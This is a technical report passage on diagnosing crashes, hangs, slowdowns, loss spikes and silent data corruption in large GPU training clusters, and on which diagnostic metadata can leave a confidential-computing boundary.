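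An extra hour of diagnosis wastes 100,000 GPU-hours, because every GPU has to wait. The total loss depends on how many failures need a person. In the example with a failure every 26 minutes, if one failure in ten takes an extra hour, the cluster loses an hour for every 4.4 hours of training, or nearly a fifth of its time. If only three failures in 419 need a person, as in the Llama 3 run, the loss is under 2%. Restarts take additional time. Salpekar and colleagues found that a synchronous restart of 100,000 GPUs takes up to 10 minutes. With a failure every 18 minutes, restarts of that length would leave only 44% of the time for training.

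In case (b), waking a researcher could use up such an hour even if the repair is easy, but engineers have ways to keep the cluster from sitting idle in the meantime. ByteDance's system removes every suspect machine and restarts the job before anyone knows the cause. It may remove eight machines when only one or two are faulty. After one hang, it removed six, and days of testing later showed that two had defective GPU cores. Many faults are never explained. Across 19 of ByteDance's largest jobs, 23% of failures went away when the system tried again.

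Meta's approach splits the cluster into groups of a few thousand GPUs that each hold a copy of the model. If one GPU fails, its group restarts while the others continue. In tests with 98,000 GPUs, this cut the stall from 10 minutes to three. The approach helps less with silent corruption, because a group that has not crashed keeps sending wrong results to the others.

### One run, in the order the engineers looked

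Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* describes how a team trained SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, on 384 H100s for nearly a month. Within hours of the launch, throughput (the number of tokens the cluster processes per second) fell sharply and kept dropping. The engineers worked through the problem in this order:

1. They listed what had changed since their test runs: the dataset was larger, the run had more steps, and the hardware might have deteriorated.
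2. They suspected hardware and checked the monitoring metrics for each machine. The large drop coincided with spikes in the time it took to read from disk.
3. They looked at the storage system, which was too full to keep the 24-terabyte dataset ready for use and was moving parts of it to slower storage during training. They copied the data to each machine's own disks.
4. The smaller drops continued, and the hardware metrics looked normal. The engineers ran the job on a single machine and saw the same drops, whichever machine they chose. That ruled out a hardware fault.
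5. They shortened the run, and the drops became smaller. This pointed to the software that loads the data, so they read its code. It built an index that grew with the number of steps and used up shared memory.

The team switched to an older data loader and throughput recovered, but the loss curve looked noisier. They remembered a similar bug from an earlier project and checked how the loader ordered the text. It read each document from start to finish, so one long, low-quality file could fill a whole batch. They reshuffled the data, which took about an hour.

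The last fault showed up in test scores but not in any log or in the loss. About one trillion tokens into the run, the model was scoring worse than its smaller predecessor had at the same stage. The team trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model twice, once with each layer split across two GPUs and once without, and the split version was worse. Comparing the two models' weights showed that both halves of the split model had started from the same random numbers. The team corrected one line of code within a day of noticing the gap and restarted the whole run.

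Dashboards and small test runs were enough to narrow down the throughput problem. To find the other two faults, the engineers had to know how the data was arranged and compare the weights of two models.

### What engineers examine

- Device health counters are readings that a component or its driver reports, such as temperature, memory errors, lost network packets and whether a link is up. NVIDIA's driver also writes numeric fault codes, called XIDs, to the system log. XID 79, for example, means that the GPU has dropped off the machine's internal bus. Lablup analysed 751 metrics of this general kind and found none that stood out before every type of failure.
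- Scalar metrics are single numbers that the training program reports at regular intervals, including the loss, the throughput and the gradient norm, which measures the overall size of the gradient. ByteDance's system treats a fivefold jump in the loss or the gradient norm as a sign of a fault.
- Text logs hold the lines that the training program, its libraries and the operating system print, along with the exit code of a program that has stopped. They contain whatever the programmers chose to print, such as error messages, file paths, settings and sometimes pieces of data.
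- Stack traces usually give the source file and line number of each function as well as its name. Some tools can also print the values of the variables in those functions.
- Collective traces record which operations the GPUs entered, which GPUs took part and when each operation started and finished. The recorder that Meta used for Llama 3 also saves stack traces. Meta's newer records take up less than a megabyte per GPU, and a tool collects them every 5 to 20 seconds.
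- Profiler traces give the name, start time and duration of each function or data copy on the CPU and GPU.
- Tensor statistics are summaries calculated from weights, gradients or activations, such as the largest value or the norm of each layer. In one case at Meta, a summary was not enough. Engineers found 32 neighbouring weights, out of two trillion, that had suddenly jumped by more than ten million, and used their position in the model to identify the faulty server.
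- Data batches contain the tokens (the numbered pieces of text) that the GPUs were processing at a given step, often with a record of the files they came from.
- Checkpoints, with their full copy of the weights, also help with diagnosis. Meta's engineers run the same short training job several times and compare the checkpoints to find servers that occasionally calculate wrongly.
- Crash dumps are copies of a program's memory at the moment it failed. A dump from the CPU side can include code, settings and the text waiting for the GPU. A full dump of one B200 GPU can run to 192 gigabytes of weights, gradients and activations.

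## Can crashed, hung and slow runs be diagnosed from metadata?

When a run stops, the engineer on call has to find the faulty machine, remove it and restart the run. Finding out why the machine failed can wait until the cluster is working again. *Evolution of Aegis* (Dong, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes a diagnosis system at Alibaba Cloud that locates the faulty device, which engineers isolate before they look for the root cause. This separation matters for confidential training because locating a machine takes much less information than explaining its failure.

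Metadata here means information about a computation other than its contents: which operations each GPU ran, in what order, how long they took and which error codes the hardware raised.

### How engineers find a hung collective

PyTorch, an open-source framework widely used for training, can detect hangs. It places a marker on the GPU before and after each collective, and a watchdog on the CPU checks whether the GPU has reached the second marker. If the GPU takes longer than the time limit, which is ten minutes by default, the watchdog stops the job with a timeout error. The error gives little information about the cause. According to PyTorch's *Flight Recorder*, an account based on jobs at Meta, the GPU that reports the timeout first is rarely the one that caused it and was usually waiting for another GPU.

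Flight Recorder is also the name of the tool that fills this gap. For each GPU, it keeps a list of recent collectives in the CPU's memory, 2,000 entries by default, and overwrites the oldest. An entry contains:

- a sequence number, which counts the collectives within one group of GPUs;
- the operation, such as all-reduce;
- the size and number format of the tensors going in and out;
- the state, which is "scheduled" once the CPU has requested the operation, then "started" and finally "completed";
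- the call stack that led to the request.

The records also list the members of each group. When one watchdog expires, PyTorch alerts every process over a separate network connection, and each process writes its records to disk. At Meta, nearly all timeouts produce a complete set of records.

The current successor is part of TorchComms, a newer PyTorch communication library. With a companion tool called Debug Server, it can write out the records every few seconds without waiting for a timeout. PyTorch's *Debugging Hangs with Flight Recorder Using TorchComms and Debug Server* demonstrates this with two processes, one of which sleeps before its fifth collective. Warnings that identify the sleeping process appear every three seconds, starting well before the 15-second timeout.

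Neither version needs the performance counters or kernel traces that CC mode disables. The watchdog uses CUDA events, whose timings are unreliable in CC mode, but it should still work because it only checks whether an event has happened. An optional field that records how long each collective took is less likely to work.

### Eight GPUs, one missing

Suppose eight GPUs, numbered 0 to 7, form one group and have completed 1,041 collectives. The next is an all-reduce, and GPU 5 never enters it because its data loader is stuck.

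| GPU | Last collective scheduled | Last collective completed | State of number 1,042 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7 | 1,042 | 1,041 | Started |
| 5 | 1,041 | 1,041 | No entry |

The diagnosis then runs as follows:

1. After ten minutes, the watchdog for GPU 2 reports a timeout. GPU 2 is healthy.
2. PyTorch alerts all eight processes, and each writes out its records.
3. An analysis program sorts the records by group and lines them up by sequence number.
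4. Number 1,041 has eight completed entries. Number 1,042 has only seven, so the program subtracts the GPUs that took part from the members of the group: {0, …, 7} − {0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7} = {5}.
5. The engineer removes the machine that contains GPU 5 and restarts from the last checkpoint.

If GPU 5 had entered a different operation as its number 1,042, no GPU would be missing, but the operation name in GPU 5's record would differ from the name in the other seven. That mismatch would still point to GPU 5.

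Large models complicate this because each GPU belongs to several groups. Suppose GPUs 0 to 3 form one team and GPUs 4 to 7 another. Each GPU exchanges data within its team, then with a partner in the other team: 0 with 4, 1 with 5, 2 with 6 and 3 with 7. If GPU 5 stops before the team exchange, GPUs 4, 6 and 7 wait for it there, while the first team finishes its own exchange and waits for its partners. All four GPUs in the second team are then missing from a collective, but 4, 6 and 7 are waiting in another one. GPU 5 is the only missing GPU that isn't waiting for another, so it caused the hang. Such chains are harder to follow across thousands of GPUs. *Mycroft* (2025), a system for tracing dependencies between collectives, describes real-time diagnosis as still challenging.

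### Which fields reveal the model or the code

PyTorch publishes an example record that contains the path of a test program, the line number of the call and the size of the tensor, 3 by 4. In a real run, these fields could contain the path of the lab's training script and the dimensions of a layer.

| Field | Reveals architecture or code? | Does diagnosis survive without it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence number | Slightly: collectives per step hint at how the lab splits the model | No, since nothing else reliably lines up the records |
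| Group members | Yes: the layout of the model across GPUs | No, but the comparison can run inside the CVM |
| State | No | Partly: a missing GPU still shows, but a network stall is harder to recognise |
| Operation | Yes: the mix of operations points to the method of splitting the model | Partly: mismatched operations go unnoticed |
| Tensor size | Yes: the dimensions of layers | Partly: mismatched sizes go unnoticed |
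| Number format | Slightly: the precision used in training | Partly: mismatched formats go unnoticed |
| Times | Slightly: how long parts of the model take | Yes for hangs, but not for slow GPUs |
| Call stack | Yes: function names, file names and line numbers | Yes for finding the GPU, often not for finding a bug |

The analysis program could therefore run inside the CVM with access to every field and export only the number of the suspect GPU. An infrastructure engineer in case (b) could act on that number alone. PyTorch's function for retrieving the records includes the stacks by default but has an option to leave them out. Users can also replace the component that writes the records to disk, so a lab could use its own version to restrict what leaves the CVM.

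### Hangs that need more than a missing GPU

A hang is easiest to diagnose when a GPU never enters a collective, but such hangs may not be common. *CCL-D* (Gu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) classified a year of hangs on clusters at the Chinese payments company Ant Group. In 11.8% of them, a GPU had not entered the collective. In 58.9%, GPUs in the same group were carrying out inconsistent operations, and in 29.3% the hardware or a driver failed partway through. Meta attributes a similar share of its timeouts, 20% to 30%, to network or hardware problems, and more than 60% to CPU-side problems, such as slow data loading or GPUs following different branches of the code. Three of the four training frameworks behind Meta's figures serve recommendation systems, so the proportions may differ for language models.

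Hangs and slowdowns also take a disproportionate amount of engineers' time. On a cluster of 1,000 GPUs, Ant Group counted 91 interruptions in three months. About 32 were hangs or slowdowns, which took 70 hours to diagnose, or 2.2 hours each. The others averaged about 50 minutes.

CCL-D modifies the collective communication library to count each GPU's sends and receives within a collective. Two GPUs may have entered the same number of collectives while one has sent fewer pieces of data, which a list of collectives would not show. The system also compares the operation, its algorithm, its protocol and the data size across GPUs. On a 4,000-GPU cluster, it located affected GPUs within six minutes and slowed training by less than 1%. Gu and colleagues claim almost complete coverage of the known types of hang and slowdown, but this is little evidence of how well it would detect unfamiliar ones.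 CCL-D identifies the affected GPU and a probable cause, but not the switch or router that may be responsible.

Metadata is weaker at explaining an inconsistency. In one case at Meta, a job hung because some GPUs skipped a collective that gathered performance metrics. Engineers compared call stacks and found a faulty condition in the training code that skipped the step for certain data. In another case, all the GPUs seemed to be performing the same all-to-all exchange, but the call stacks showed that they were in two consecutive ones. Wrong input sizes had let some GPUs finish the first exchange early.

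Engineers can do some of this comparison without reading the stacks. Meta's display gives each combination of operation and call stack its own colour, and engineers look for the GPU whose colours differ. A random label for each call stack would work as well. The infrastructure engineer could then see that GPU 5 was at location 17 while the others were at location 18, and a researcher with the list of labels could look up the code. This would have exposed the confusion between the two all-to-all exchanges, but someone would still have had to read the code to fix the faulty condition.

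PyTorch also recommends collecting CPU call stacks when a timeout occurs, because a list of collectives doesn't show what a missing GPU's program was doing instead. In the Debug Server demonstration, the stacks showed the line where the process had gone to sleep. If a lab chooses not to write out these stacks, a stuck data loader and a stuck error handler may look the same.

### Finding a slow GPU without a profiler

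Lablup found that slow machines do not necessarily raise an error code. Step time alone does not identify them either, because in a synchronous run every machine waits for the slowest. Engineers can instead separate the time each GPU spends computing from the time it spends in the collective.

The GPUs in an all-reduce finish together, so the time each one computes beforehand plus the time it spends in the all-reduce is roughly the same for all of them. The GPU that computes longest therefore spends the least time in the all-reduce.

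Suppose that seven GPUs compute for 800 milliseconds and the eighth for 1,000. The exchange itself takes 100 milliseconds once everyone has arrived. The seven fast GPUs spend 300 milliseconds in the collective, including 200 spent waiting, and the slow one spends 100. The average is

(7 × 300 + 100) ÷ 8 = 275 ms.

Aegis, the Alibaba system, flags a GPU whose time in the collective is below 0.8 times the average. That threshold is 220 milliseconds here, so Aegis would flag the eighth GPU. In this example, it would catch any delay above about 29 milliseconds, or 3.6% of the computing time. This method needs accurate timings but no kernel profile. In CC mode, a lab would have to take the timings with the GPU's global timer or an ordinary clock instead of CUDA events.

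Ant Group's engineers consider timings of this kind imprecise because clocks on different machines drift apart and some collectives last only microseconds. CCL-D instead measures how fast each GPU sends data. In Ant Group's data, 81.8% of slowdowns began in the computation before the collective, 11.1% began in the network, and the rest involved both. So looking for GPUs that arrive late at the collective should catch most cases. Temperature and clock speed can then show whether a late GPU is overheating, and a slow data loader may show up in CPU activity or disk traffic.

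### Diagnosis from health metrics alone

*Minder* (Deng, Shi and colleagues, 2024) describes a system ByteDance uses to find faulty machines from health metrics, without looking at collectives. The system samples each machine's CPU, GPU, memory, disk and network activity once a second. In a synchronous job, the curves for these metrics look much alike on every machine, so the system looks for a machine whose curve differs from the rest for longer than a brief fluctuation. It needs no fixed definition of normal, which varies from job to job. Comparing machines with each other also suits confidential computing, because overhead that slows all machines equally does not make any one of them stand out.

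Deng and colleagues ran Minder on ByteDance's production jobs for over a year. It reacted in 3.6 seconds on average. Its precision was 0.904, so roughly one alarm in ten was false. Its F1-score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.893. Together these imply a recall of about 0.88, so Minder missed about one fault in eight.

No single metric covers all faults. Uncorrected memory errors and related faults, the largest group at 38.9%, changed CPU usage in 80% of cases and GPU usage in 66%. When the connection between a GPU and the rest of its machine slowed down, GPU usage changed in only 8% of cases, but the network's pause signals rose in all of them. In one such incident, 128 machines slowed down for 40 minutes while several teams looked for the cause. Faults in optical cables were the hardest to find, because a bad cable at a switch can disturb many machines at once, so that no machine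 stands out.

In a confidential run, the data Minder uses would be split between the cloud host and the customer. The host could still read pause signals and traffic at its switches and see how much processor time the CVM used. Only software inside the CVM could report GPU and memory use there. Either party could run a version of Minder on its own share of the data, but would probably miss more faults.

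### Diagnosis by a cloud provider that cannot read the code

Aegis is the closest existing test of case (a). Alibaba Cloud built it to work without monitoring or changing customers' training code, because customers will not allow either.

The first version of Aegis, from September 2023, relied on logs from the operating system, the training job, the network cards and the switches. If a machine reported a serious fault, Aegis removed it and restarted the job. If connection errors pointed to one or two machines, it removed them. Otherwise, it looked for one GPU common to the failed connections, then checked the configuration and the network. As a last resort, it took all the machines out of service and trained known models on smaller and smaller sets of them until it found the faulty hardware. Dong and colleagues found that 71% of failures that looked like network problems were not caused by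 the network.

Much of this would stop working under confidential computing. The host would have only its switch logs and whatever the customer chose to share, because the operating system's log and the training output are inside the CVM.

The second version suits confidential training better. Alibaba replaced the customer's collective communication library with its own modified version, which required no change to the training code. For each GPU, the library counts the collectives launched, the data transfers requested and the transfers completed. A GPU that has launched fewer collectives than the others failed during computation. A GPU that has requested more transfers than it has completed is involved in a communication failure, and Aegis checks the network at both ends. A CVM could export these three counts, but the modified library handles readable gradients, so the lab would have to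 inspect it and include it in the approved measurement.

Alibaba measured the effect of Aegis on its own language-model team, because it does not publish data about outside customers. Idle time during diagnosis fell by 71% in the month after the first version and by a further 91% after the second, a total reduction of about 97%. The share of failures that Aegis could diagnose without taking machines out of service rose from 77% to nearly 100%. These before-and-after comparisons do not isolate the effect of Aegis, because the team's jobs also grew more than fortyfold during the period. That growth probably made the improvement harder to achieve.

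Aegis missed or could not explain several faults:

- A switch silently dropped packets larger than one kilobyte during a job on 1,500 GPUs. Alibaba's network test used 64-byte packets and found nothing. The machine-by-machine search also failed, because it kept test traffic away from that layer of the network.
- Training slowed down because of a bug in the network cards' software. Aegis attributed the delays to communication on many machines, but removing those machines helped only briefly. Engineers had to reproduce the problem on test machines to find the bug.
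- With the first version, some failures did not recur with the known models. Engineers had to work closely with customers to reproduce them.
- Aegis compares more than 20 health metrics across machines to find slowdowns. This fails when the metrics change on all machines together.

Dong and colleagues also say that information about collectives is not enough to find root causes. *L4* (2025) supports this with a study of 428 failure reports from a large cloud vendor's AI platform, 89.9% of which required detailed manual analysis of logs. The near-100% figure for Aegis is consistent with this because it counts a failure as diagnosed once the system has identified what to remove. A lab that exports only metadata will therefore have to do much of the root-cause analysis itself, inside the trust boundary.

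One option is for customers to diagnose these runs themselves. *TSGuard* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that providers often take several days to resolve incidents that customers report, and describes a system of AI agents that customers can use to diagnose problems. In a confidential run, such agents could read full logs as long as they and the models behind them ran inside the trust boundary. Alibaba Cloud's *GPU diagnosis* describes a self-service tool that customers can already use for hangs, slow machines and GPU errors.

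To diagnose slowdowns, newer systems collect more detailed data. *EROICA* (Guan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes another Alibaba system, which profiles functions while a job runs and compares the results across machines. It has operated for a year and a half on about 100,000 GPUs and diagnosed difficult performance problems with 97.5% success. Alibaba built EROICA in addition to Aegis, suggesting that counts and timings left many slowdowns unexplained. *FLARE* (2026) describes a tracing program for the whole training stack, which ran for over eight months on 6,000 GPUs. These results probably do not carry over to confidential training, because CC mode blocks the usual way of tracing GPU kernels.

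### Error codes and who can read them

GPU error codes are among the safest and most useful signals because they identify a type of fault and contain no information about the model. Dong and colleagues distinguish codes that require action from codes that engineers can usually ignore for the moment. XID 48 (a double-bit memory error) and XIDs 94 and 95 (other uncorrectable memory errors) cause failures. XIDs 63, 64 and 92 also concern memory but do not stop a job. Many machines report harmless codes near a crash, and removing all of those machines would waste much of the cluster.

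In an ordinary cluster, the operator reads all these signals. Once a GPU belongs to a CVM, access depends on which side of the boundary each signal comes from:

- The driver that writes XID codes runs inside the CVM, so the cloud host cannot read them unless software in the CVM exports them. In case (a) the lab's engineers can read them directly, while in cases (b) and (c) the infrastructure engineers depend on an export.
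- Error-correction counters record memory errors, including those the hardware has repaired. Software inside the CVM can get them from the driver. A lab should ask its provider whether the basic health data that the host still sees includes them.
- Links between GPUs in one server report their errors through the driver, so those also stay inside the CVM at first.
- Switches, cables and optical modules belong to the host, which can read their error counts as before. This matters because the lab's engineers usually can't. Finding a faulty link may therefore require the host and the lab to compare times.

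A small program in the CVM could export the XID number, the GPU's position and the time. It should not copy the whole log line, which can include the name of the running process. If the CVM freezes or loses its network connection, the program can't report the XID number, so the host has to decide whether to remove the machine knowing only that it has gone silent.

A provider can avoid some of these faults by testing machines before a customer's secrets reach them. At Alibaba, 73% of failed jobs failed within their first ten minutes, often because of existing faults. Its engineers now test each machine's settings, GPUs, memory and connections just before handing it over. The tests take less than ten minutes and catch problems on 1% to 2% of machines. The team's job restarts fell by about 84%. In a confidential cluster, approved test software could run inside the CVM before the lab's key server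 releases any keys.

### When the vendor needs the logs

When a GPU fails, its manufacturer may want the logs before replacing it. Under confidential computing, the driver's logs are inside the CVM, so the cloud host cannot hand them over. The lab can export the error codes, ask the manufacturer to accept less information, or release more detailed material under the emergency-access procedures.

Alibaba's practice suggests that a provider often doesn't need the customer's logs. After isolating a machine, Alibaba's technicians reboot it, check the installation and stress-test the processors, memory and links. A machine that passes returns to service. If it passes three times but keeps causing failures, they send it for repair anyway, which can take weeks or months. All of this can happen after the customer's job has moved elsewhere and a reset has wiped the GPU. Alibaba reported the network-card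 bug after reproducing it on test machines, and the vendor confirmed it.

The method is slow for faults that appear only under the customer's real workload. Dong and colleagues say that choosing between a reboot and a repair is an open problem even with full access to the machine. A host without the error codes would have to rely on repeated failures, so some defective GPUs would probably return to other jobs before anyone withdrew them. Exporting the codes and each GPU's count of past failures would reduce this risk with almost no loss of secrecy.

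### The verdict by type of fault

The verdicts below assume that software inside the CVM can compare full records and export short results, and that an infrastructure engineer sees only those results. Loss spikes and silent data corruption are a separate problem.

| Fault | Verdict | Metadata that helps | What still needs more access |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU or memory failure with a clear error code | Solved | XID code and GPU position | Little, apart from some vendor repairs |
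| A GPU that never enters a collective | Solved for finding the GPU, partly for the cause | Sequence numbers and group members | CPU call stacks, to see where the program stopped |
| GPUs that enter different operations or use different sizes | Partly solved | Comparison inside the CVM, labels for call stacks | Training code, to find the faulty branch |
| Failed link or network card | Mostly solved | Transfer counts, switch errors | Joint work by host and lab on faults in shared switches |
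| One slow GPU or machine | Mostly solved | Time in collectives, health metrics | GPU profiles, if temperature, disk and network look normal |
| A slowdown on all GPUs, or uneven work between them | Not solved | Step time shows only that the run is slow | Profiles and training code |
| A crash caused by the training code | Not solved | Exit code and GPU position | Log text, call stacks and sometimes memory |

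## Can loss spikes and silent errors be diagnosed without reading tensors or data?

When a run stops, comparing the GPUs usually shows which one to remove. Numerical problems are harder to diagnose because every GPU may be running at normal speed while the loss jumps. Engineers normally read the batch, inspect the gradients layer by layer and rerun the step by hand, which exposes plaintext. A program inside the CVM can do much of this work and export only its conclusion. It can catch most visible spikes, restart the run and often tell a faulty GPU from other causes. It is much worse at explaining a bug that nobody has seen before.

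### What counts as a spike

The loss wobbles from step to step, so a monitor needs a rule for deciding when it has jumped. The K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence released six open models with their training logs. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), the team scores each step with

z = (loss − median) ÷ (1.4826 × MAD)

where the median covers a trailing window of 1% of the run, and MAD, the median absolute deviation, measures how much the loss normally varies in that window. A spike begins when z exceeds 5 and ends when z has stayed below 2 for three steps.

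By this rule, the team's largest model, with 375 billion parameters, had 376 spikes in 450,000 steps. Most were short. In one, the loss rose from 0.89 to 1.07 for a single step and training continued unharmed. In another, it climbed from about 0.9 to 5.4 and stayed above 2 for 151 steps. The team went back about 2,100 steps and retrained, and the spike did not recur at that point.

Labs usually leave narrow spikes alone and intervene in wide ones, as the K2 Team did with its earlier model in *K2-V2* (2025). *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a paper on the 300-billion-parameter model Ling, reports that wide spikes can push benchmark scores close to random guessing. But experts sometimes disagree about the same curve. When Marin published its loss curve, some readers thought the spikes had doomed the run, while others thought they were harmless because the loss recovered quickly.

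### Four causes and how to tell them apart

A batch of garbled or unusual text raises the loss because the model predicts such text badly. Engineers can read the batch to check it, or skip it and keep training. Google's engineers saw roughly 20 loss spikes while training PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model, and each time they went back about 100 steps and skipped the batch that had triggered the spike, according to *COPUS* (2026), a paper on choosing batch sizes during training.

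A skipped batch doesn't necessarily contain faulty text. Ling's developers attribute spikes to particular combinations of data and optimizer state, so a batch that causes a spike at one step may be harmless later. They return skipped data to later batches at random. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) describes spikes that appeared under several random orderings of the training data, which also suggests that a single bad batch wasn't the cause.

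**Unstable optimisation.** The update can be too large for the shape of the loss. Suppose the loss depends on one weight as ½λw², where λ is the curvature. One training step gives

w_new = w − ηλw = (1 − ηλ)w

so the weight moves towards the minimum only if λ is below 2/η. Above that, each step overshoots by more than the last. Adam, a widely used optimizer, rescales the step for each weight using a running average of past squared gradients, so the curvature that matters is the rescaled one. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) tracked it in small networks and found spikes only when the curvature in the direction of the gradient stayed above the threshold for some time.

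Adam's running average also lags, which can cause a loss spike. In the *COPUS* experiments, the learning rate rose together with the batch size, but the average still reflected gradients from the smaller batches, and the loss spiked until the average caught up.

Lowering the learning rate is a useful test, although it changes the run. In the chemistry models it prevented the spikes but slowed learning and led to a higher final loss. The K2 Team suspects that its constant learning rate let spikes continue late into training. In its one run with a steadily falling rate, 91% of spikes came in the first 40% of the run, compared with 43% to 67% in the others. QK Norm, an architectural change, cured Marin's spikes between steps 70,000 and 80,000. It rescales the queries and keys whose comparison determines which earlier words the model attends to.

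The gradient norm gives little advance warning of loss spikes. The K2 Team tested whether it predicts them and found a signal only in the last ten steps before a spike, when a rise of one standard deviation nearly doubled the odds. The team suspects that this rise may already be part of the spike.

A software bug can look just like training instability. NVIDIA's *Gradient spikes and the SOAP preconditioner* reports tests of how several optimizers respond to a sudden gradient spike. The tests exposed a precision error in the SOAP optimizer when the GPU used a faster, less exact mode of multiplication. Engineers can test for such a bug by replaying the step with different software or higher precision.

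**Faulty hardware.** If the same calculation gives different answers on two GPUs, and the software is deterministic, one of the GPUs is wrong.

| Cause | What engineers ordinarily examine | What a program inside the CVM can do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Bad data | The text of the batch | Rerun the step with another batch |
| Unstable optimisation | Gradient norms and layer statistics | Compute the same statistics, then retry from an earlier checkpoint or with a lower learning rate |
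| Software bug | Code, and tensors from a good and a bad run | Compare short fingerprints of the tensors |
| Faulty hardware | The results of one step on two GPUs | Compare the results and export the number of the bad GPU |

### How one wrong number spreads

Data-centre GPUs protect their memory with error-correcting codes, but these don't check the calculations. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, flipped single bits in the inputs to matrix multiplications on one GPU while training small language models. Only flips in the exponent, the part of a number that sets its size, had a measurable effect on the loss.

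A flip in a higher exponent bit has a larger effect because changing exponent bit j from 0 to 1 multiplies the number by 2 to the power 2ʲ, which is 256 for j = 3 and 65,536 for j = 4. In the experiment, flips in these two bits raised the loss, and flips in higher bits produced NaN.

Now suppose 1,000 GPUs each compute a gradient of 0.00001 for the same weight, and a fault on one of them flips bit 4. That GPU sends 0.65536 into the all-reduce, and every GPU receives

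(999 × 0.00001 + 0.65536) ÷ 1,000 ≈ 0.00067

which is about 67 times too large. All 1,000 GPUs apply the same wrong update. A common safeguard compares checksums of the weights across GPUs, but here the checksums would agree. It catches a GPU whose copy has drifted from the others, and misses an error that the all-reduce has already shared.

A monitor that watches only the loss will miss some of the worst faults. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) injected faults at different points of two small models and measured the largest jump in the loss and the damage left at the end. Faults in the queries and keys barely moved the loss at first but did the most lasting damage. Faults in most other parts of the forward pass, the stage in which the model makes its predictions, caused bigger jumps that faded.

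Altenbernd and colleagues found the forward pass fairly robust and the backward pass, which computes the gradients, much more fragile. Faults in the backward pass raised the gradient norm from about 2 to between 100 and 10¹⁹. The two studies inject faults differently, and both use far higher fault rates than occur in real clusters, so they are better evidence of the effects of corruption than of its frequency.

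The rates that Google and Meta have reported from real clusters count only the corruption that somebody noticed.

### Checks that don't need a person

A program can catch some of this corruption by checking the calculation itself.

Checksums can detect errors in matrix multiplication. If C = A × B, multiplying the column sums of A by B must give the column sums of C. Checking this takes much less computation than repeating the multiplication. But the method works only for linear operations, so it leaves much of a model unprotected. Altenbernd and colleagues report that it mostly failed to find the errors when researchers tried it while training on GPU servers with real defects. This suggests that the defects lay outside the multiplication units.

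**Redundant computation.** Xia and colleagues compute the queries and keys twice, reduce each result to a 128-bit fingerprint and compare the fingerprints. For other parts of the forward pass, they compare how much each layer amplifies its input on one GPU with the median of the other GPUs. They also rescale gradients to make bit flips less harmful. In tests on models of about a billion parameters or fewer, the full method kept training close to a fault-free run and slowed it by 1.65% to 6.76%. The fingerprint check assumes the fault is temporary, since a GPU with a permanent defect may give the same wrong answer twice and produce matching fingerprints.

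Altenbernd and colleagues look for abnormally large parameter updates and repeat the last training step when they find one. This worked for models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on a single GPU.

The strongest production evidence for comparing fingerprints across a whole job comes from *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system at ByteDance. In its always-on mode, the system checks fingerprints only where GPUs exchange data, and it slows training by about 1% at most. It has found 21 machines that produced silent errors after passing the manufacturers' health checks, and engineers confirmed each one with stress tests. Nobody knows how many faulty machines it missed, so its detection rate can't be calculated.

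Fault-injection studies don't reliably show what share of real faults a detector would catch, because they measure coverage only of faults that the researchers designed. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) criticises earlier work for relying on hypothetical corruption patterns and instead simulates a data-centre GPU down to its logic gates.

None of the four checks requires a person to see a tensor. In a confidential run, they could all execute inside the trust boundary and export a GPU number and a yes-or-no result.

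### Replaying a spike inside the boundary

NVIDIA's *core.rerun_state_machine* documents a procedure in the company's training software for telling hardware faults from other causes. The procedure is off by default and returns one of three diagnoses: correct result, transient error or persistent error. The example below also changes the batch.

Suppose, for simplicity, that each GPU holds a full copy of the model. The loss is normally 0.90, but GPU 3 reports 9.00. The program has to check each GPU's own loss because averaging hides the problem. The average across 1,024 GPUs would be only 0.908 if the other 1,023 were at 0.90.

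Before anyone applies the update, the program does the following:

1. It repeats the same batch on GPU 3, with the same weights and random numbers. If the loss is no longer 9.00, it returns "transient error".
2. If GPU 3 gives 9.00 again, the program runs the same batch on GPU 4, in another machine. If GPU 4 gets a different result, the program returns "persistent error" and the number of GPU 3.
3. If GPU 4 also gives 9.00, the program gives it a reference batch whose normal loss it already knows. If the loss is normal, it returns "depends on the batch".
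4. If the loss is still high, it returns "model state or code".
5. If it cannot complete a test, it returns "inconclusive".

An infrastructure engineer in case (b) can act on the first two verdicts without help and pass the others to a researcher. Each verdict can also reveal little secret information, because there are only five possible verdicts.

| Verdict | Likely cause | What it cannot separate |
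|---|---|---|
| Transient error | A passing fault on GPU 3 | A software bug that depends on timing |
| Persistent error | A defective GPU 3 | A difference in software or settings between the two machines |
| Depends on the batch | Bad data | Unusual but valid text, or a bug that rare tokens trigger |
| Model state or code | Unstable optimisation | A bug that affects all data, or weights corrupted at an earlier step |

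The last row is the biggest gap. NVIDIA's procedure can rerun only the current step, so it misses errors that began earlier. A thousand-GPU run at ByteDance raised a gradient-norm alert after more than 3,000 steps. The cause was a bug in the code that updates the embedding table, which turns tokens into lists of numbers. Two parts of the code could write to the same place at once, and for rare token patterns this corrupted a few values on one GPU. The next step read the corrupted table, so replaying that step would reproduce the wrong result on any GPU that loaded the same weights.

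Small errors can also go undetected. Repeated calculations don't always match exactly, so NVIDIA's example allows a difference of 0.1%. When the loss was above 4, the ByteDance bug first changed it by 0.00001, more than 400 times less than that tolerance. Labs can tighten the tolerance only if they also make the software deterministic.

The replay also takes time. If the job has spare capacity, the extra runs take about as long as a few training steps. NVIDIA's version saves a checkpoint, stops the job and restarts it to run the second test on a different GPU. If the model is split across eight GPUs, the second test needs another group of eight.

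### Bugs that nobody thought to log

The main objection to this approach is that fixed checks find only the faults their designers anticipated. Engineers often find new bugs by looking at something nobody had planned to record.

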